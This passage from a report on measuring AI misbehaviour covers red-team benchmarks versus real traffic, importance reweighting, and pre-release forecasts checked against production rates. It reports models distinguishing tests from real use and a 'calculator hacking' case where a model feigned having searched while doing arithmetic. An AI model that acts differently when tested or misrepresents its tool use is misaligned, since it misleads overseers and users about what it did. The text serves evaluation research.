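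Kaur makes the general point that the harmful region can be arbitrarily rare under the test distribution and arbitrarily common in deployment, so a clean test places no limit on the deployment rate without an assumption that links the two. For example, if no kind of request is more than B times as common in use as in the test, the deployment rate is at most B times the test rate. With B = 5, the 1% limit from 300 clean attempts becomes 5%. B is hard to justify because the test provides no evidence about requests it doesn't include.

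Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Similarity based on shared words averaged 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. Similarity based on meaning averaged 0.19 and 0.055. By other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

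Kaur acknowledges that the comparison covers only ordinary use. Test attacks should look unlike ordinary queries, and they might still closely resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee a similar success probability, because a harmless rewording can change θ substantially. The figures are a good reason not to treat a benchmark rate as the rate for all traffic, but they don't show how far it is from the rate for hostile traffic.

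### When reweighting works

If the test contains the right kinds of prompts in the wrong proportions, the tester can weight each prompt's measured rate by its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test. The simplest version is to weight categories by their deployment shares. The argument that importance sampling is unbiased applies here too, with prompts in place of answers.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states two conditions for this kind of weighting. For red-team data, they require that a given prompt has the same success probability in the test as in use, and that every kind of prompt in use can appear in the test. The first condition fails if a long preceding conversation, connected tools or a new system prompt changes a prompt's success probability in deployment.

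A model that recognises tests could also break the first condition. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a GPT-5.2 detector, which labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional evaluations and 5.4% of those from real conversations. This shows that a model can distinguish tests from real use, but not how much its behaviour changes as a result.

When both conditions hold, large weights can still make the estimate imprecise. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) derives scores weighted for deployment, and their variance depends on the squares of the weights. Suppose ten of 200 test prompts belong to a category that makes up 60% of hostile use. Each of these ten gets a weight of 12, and each of the others gets 0.42. The effective number of prompts, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum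 of the squared weights, is about 27. Capping the weights would reduce the variance but bring back some of the bias.

The weights are usually estimates, and adding prompts doesn't reduce the error in them. If the tester assumes the category makes up 60% of hostile use but its real share is 30%, the reweighted rate converges on the rate for the wrong mix of hostile use.

### Rates predicted before release and observed after it

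The most direct way to check a forecast is to publish it, release the model and measure the rate again. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and retrospectively for earlier models, by replaying real conversations as described in the previous section. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content and deception about tool use, and fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the production measurements.

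Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. Much of that correlation reflects large differences between common and rare kinds of misbehaviour, which rates from an earlier model would also capture. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation beat this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

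The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, such as how tools behaved. If the software had been simulated perfectly, the largest error from using outdated conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5.

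The same automated grader produced the predicted and observed rates. Its mistakes affect both, so a forecast can closely match the observed rate even when both are wrong about how often the model misbehaves.

Outside testers lack access to recent private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection with five OpenAI models. Their predictions were off by about a factor of three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to AI agents, which is unsurprising because the WildChat conversations are short and date from 2023 and 2024.

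OpenAI's set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before was much worse than the simulation at predicting change. Among kinds of disallowed content whose production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation. This is the closest of these comparisons to a red-team test, but it still measures ordinary ChatGPT traffic, not the success of determined attackers. If the running test's 3.3% were wrong by a factor of three, like the average WildChat forecast, the true rate would be 1.1% or 9.9%. Both are outside the 95% interval of 1.7% to 4.9%, which accounts only for sampling error.
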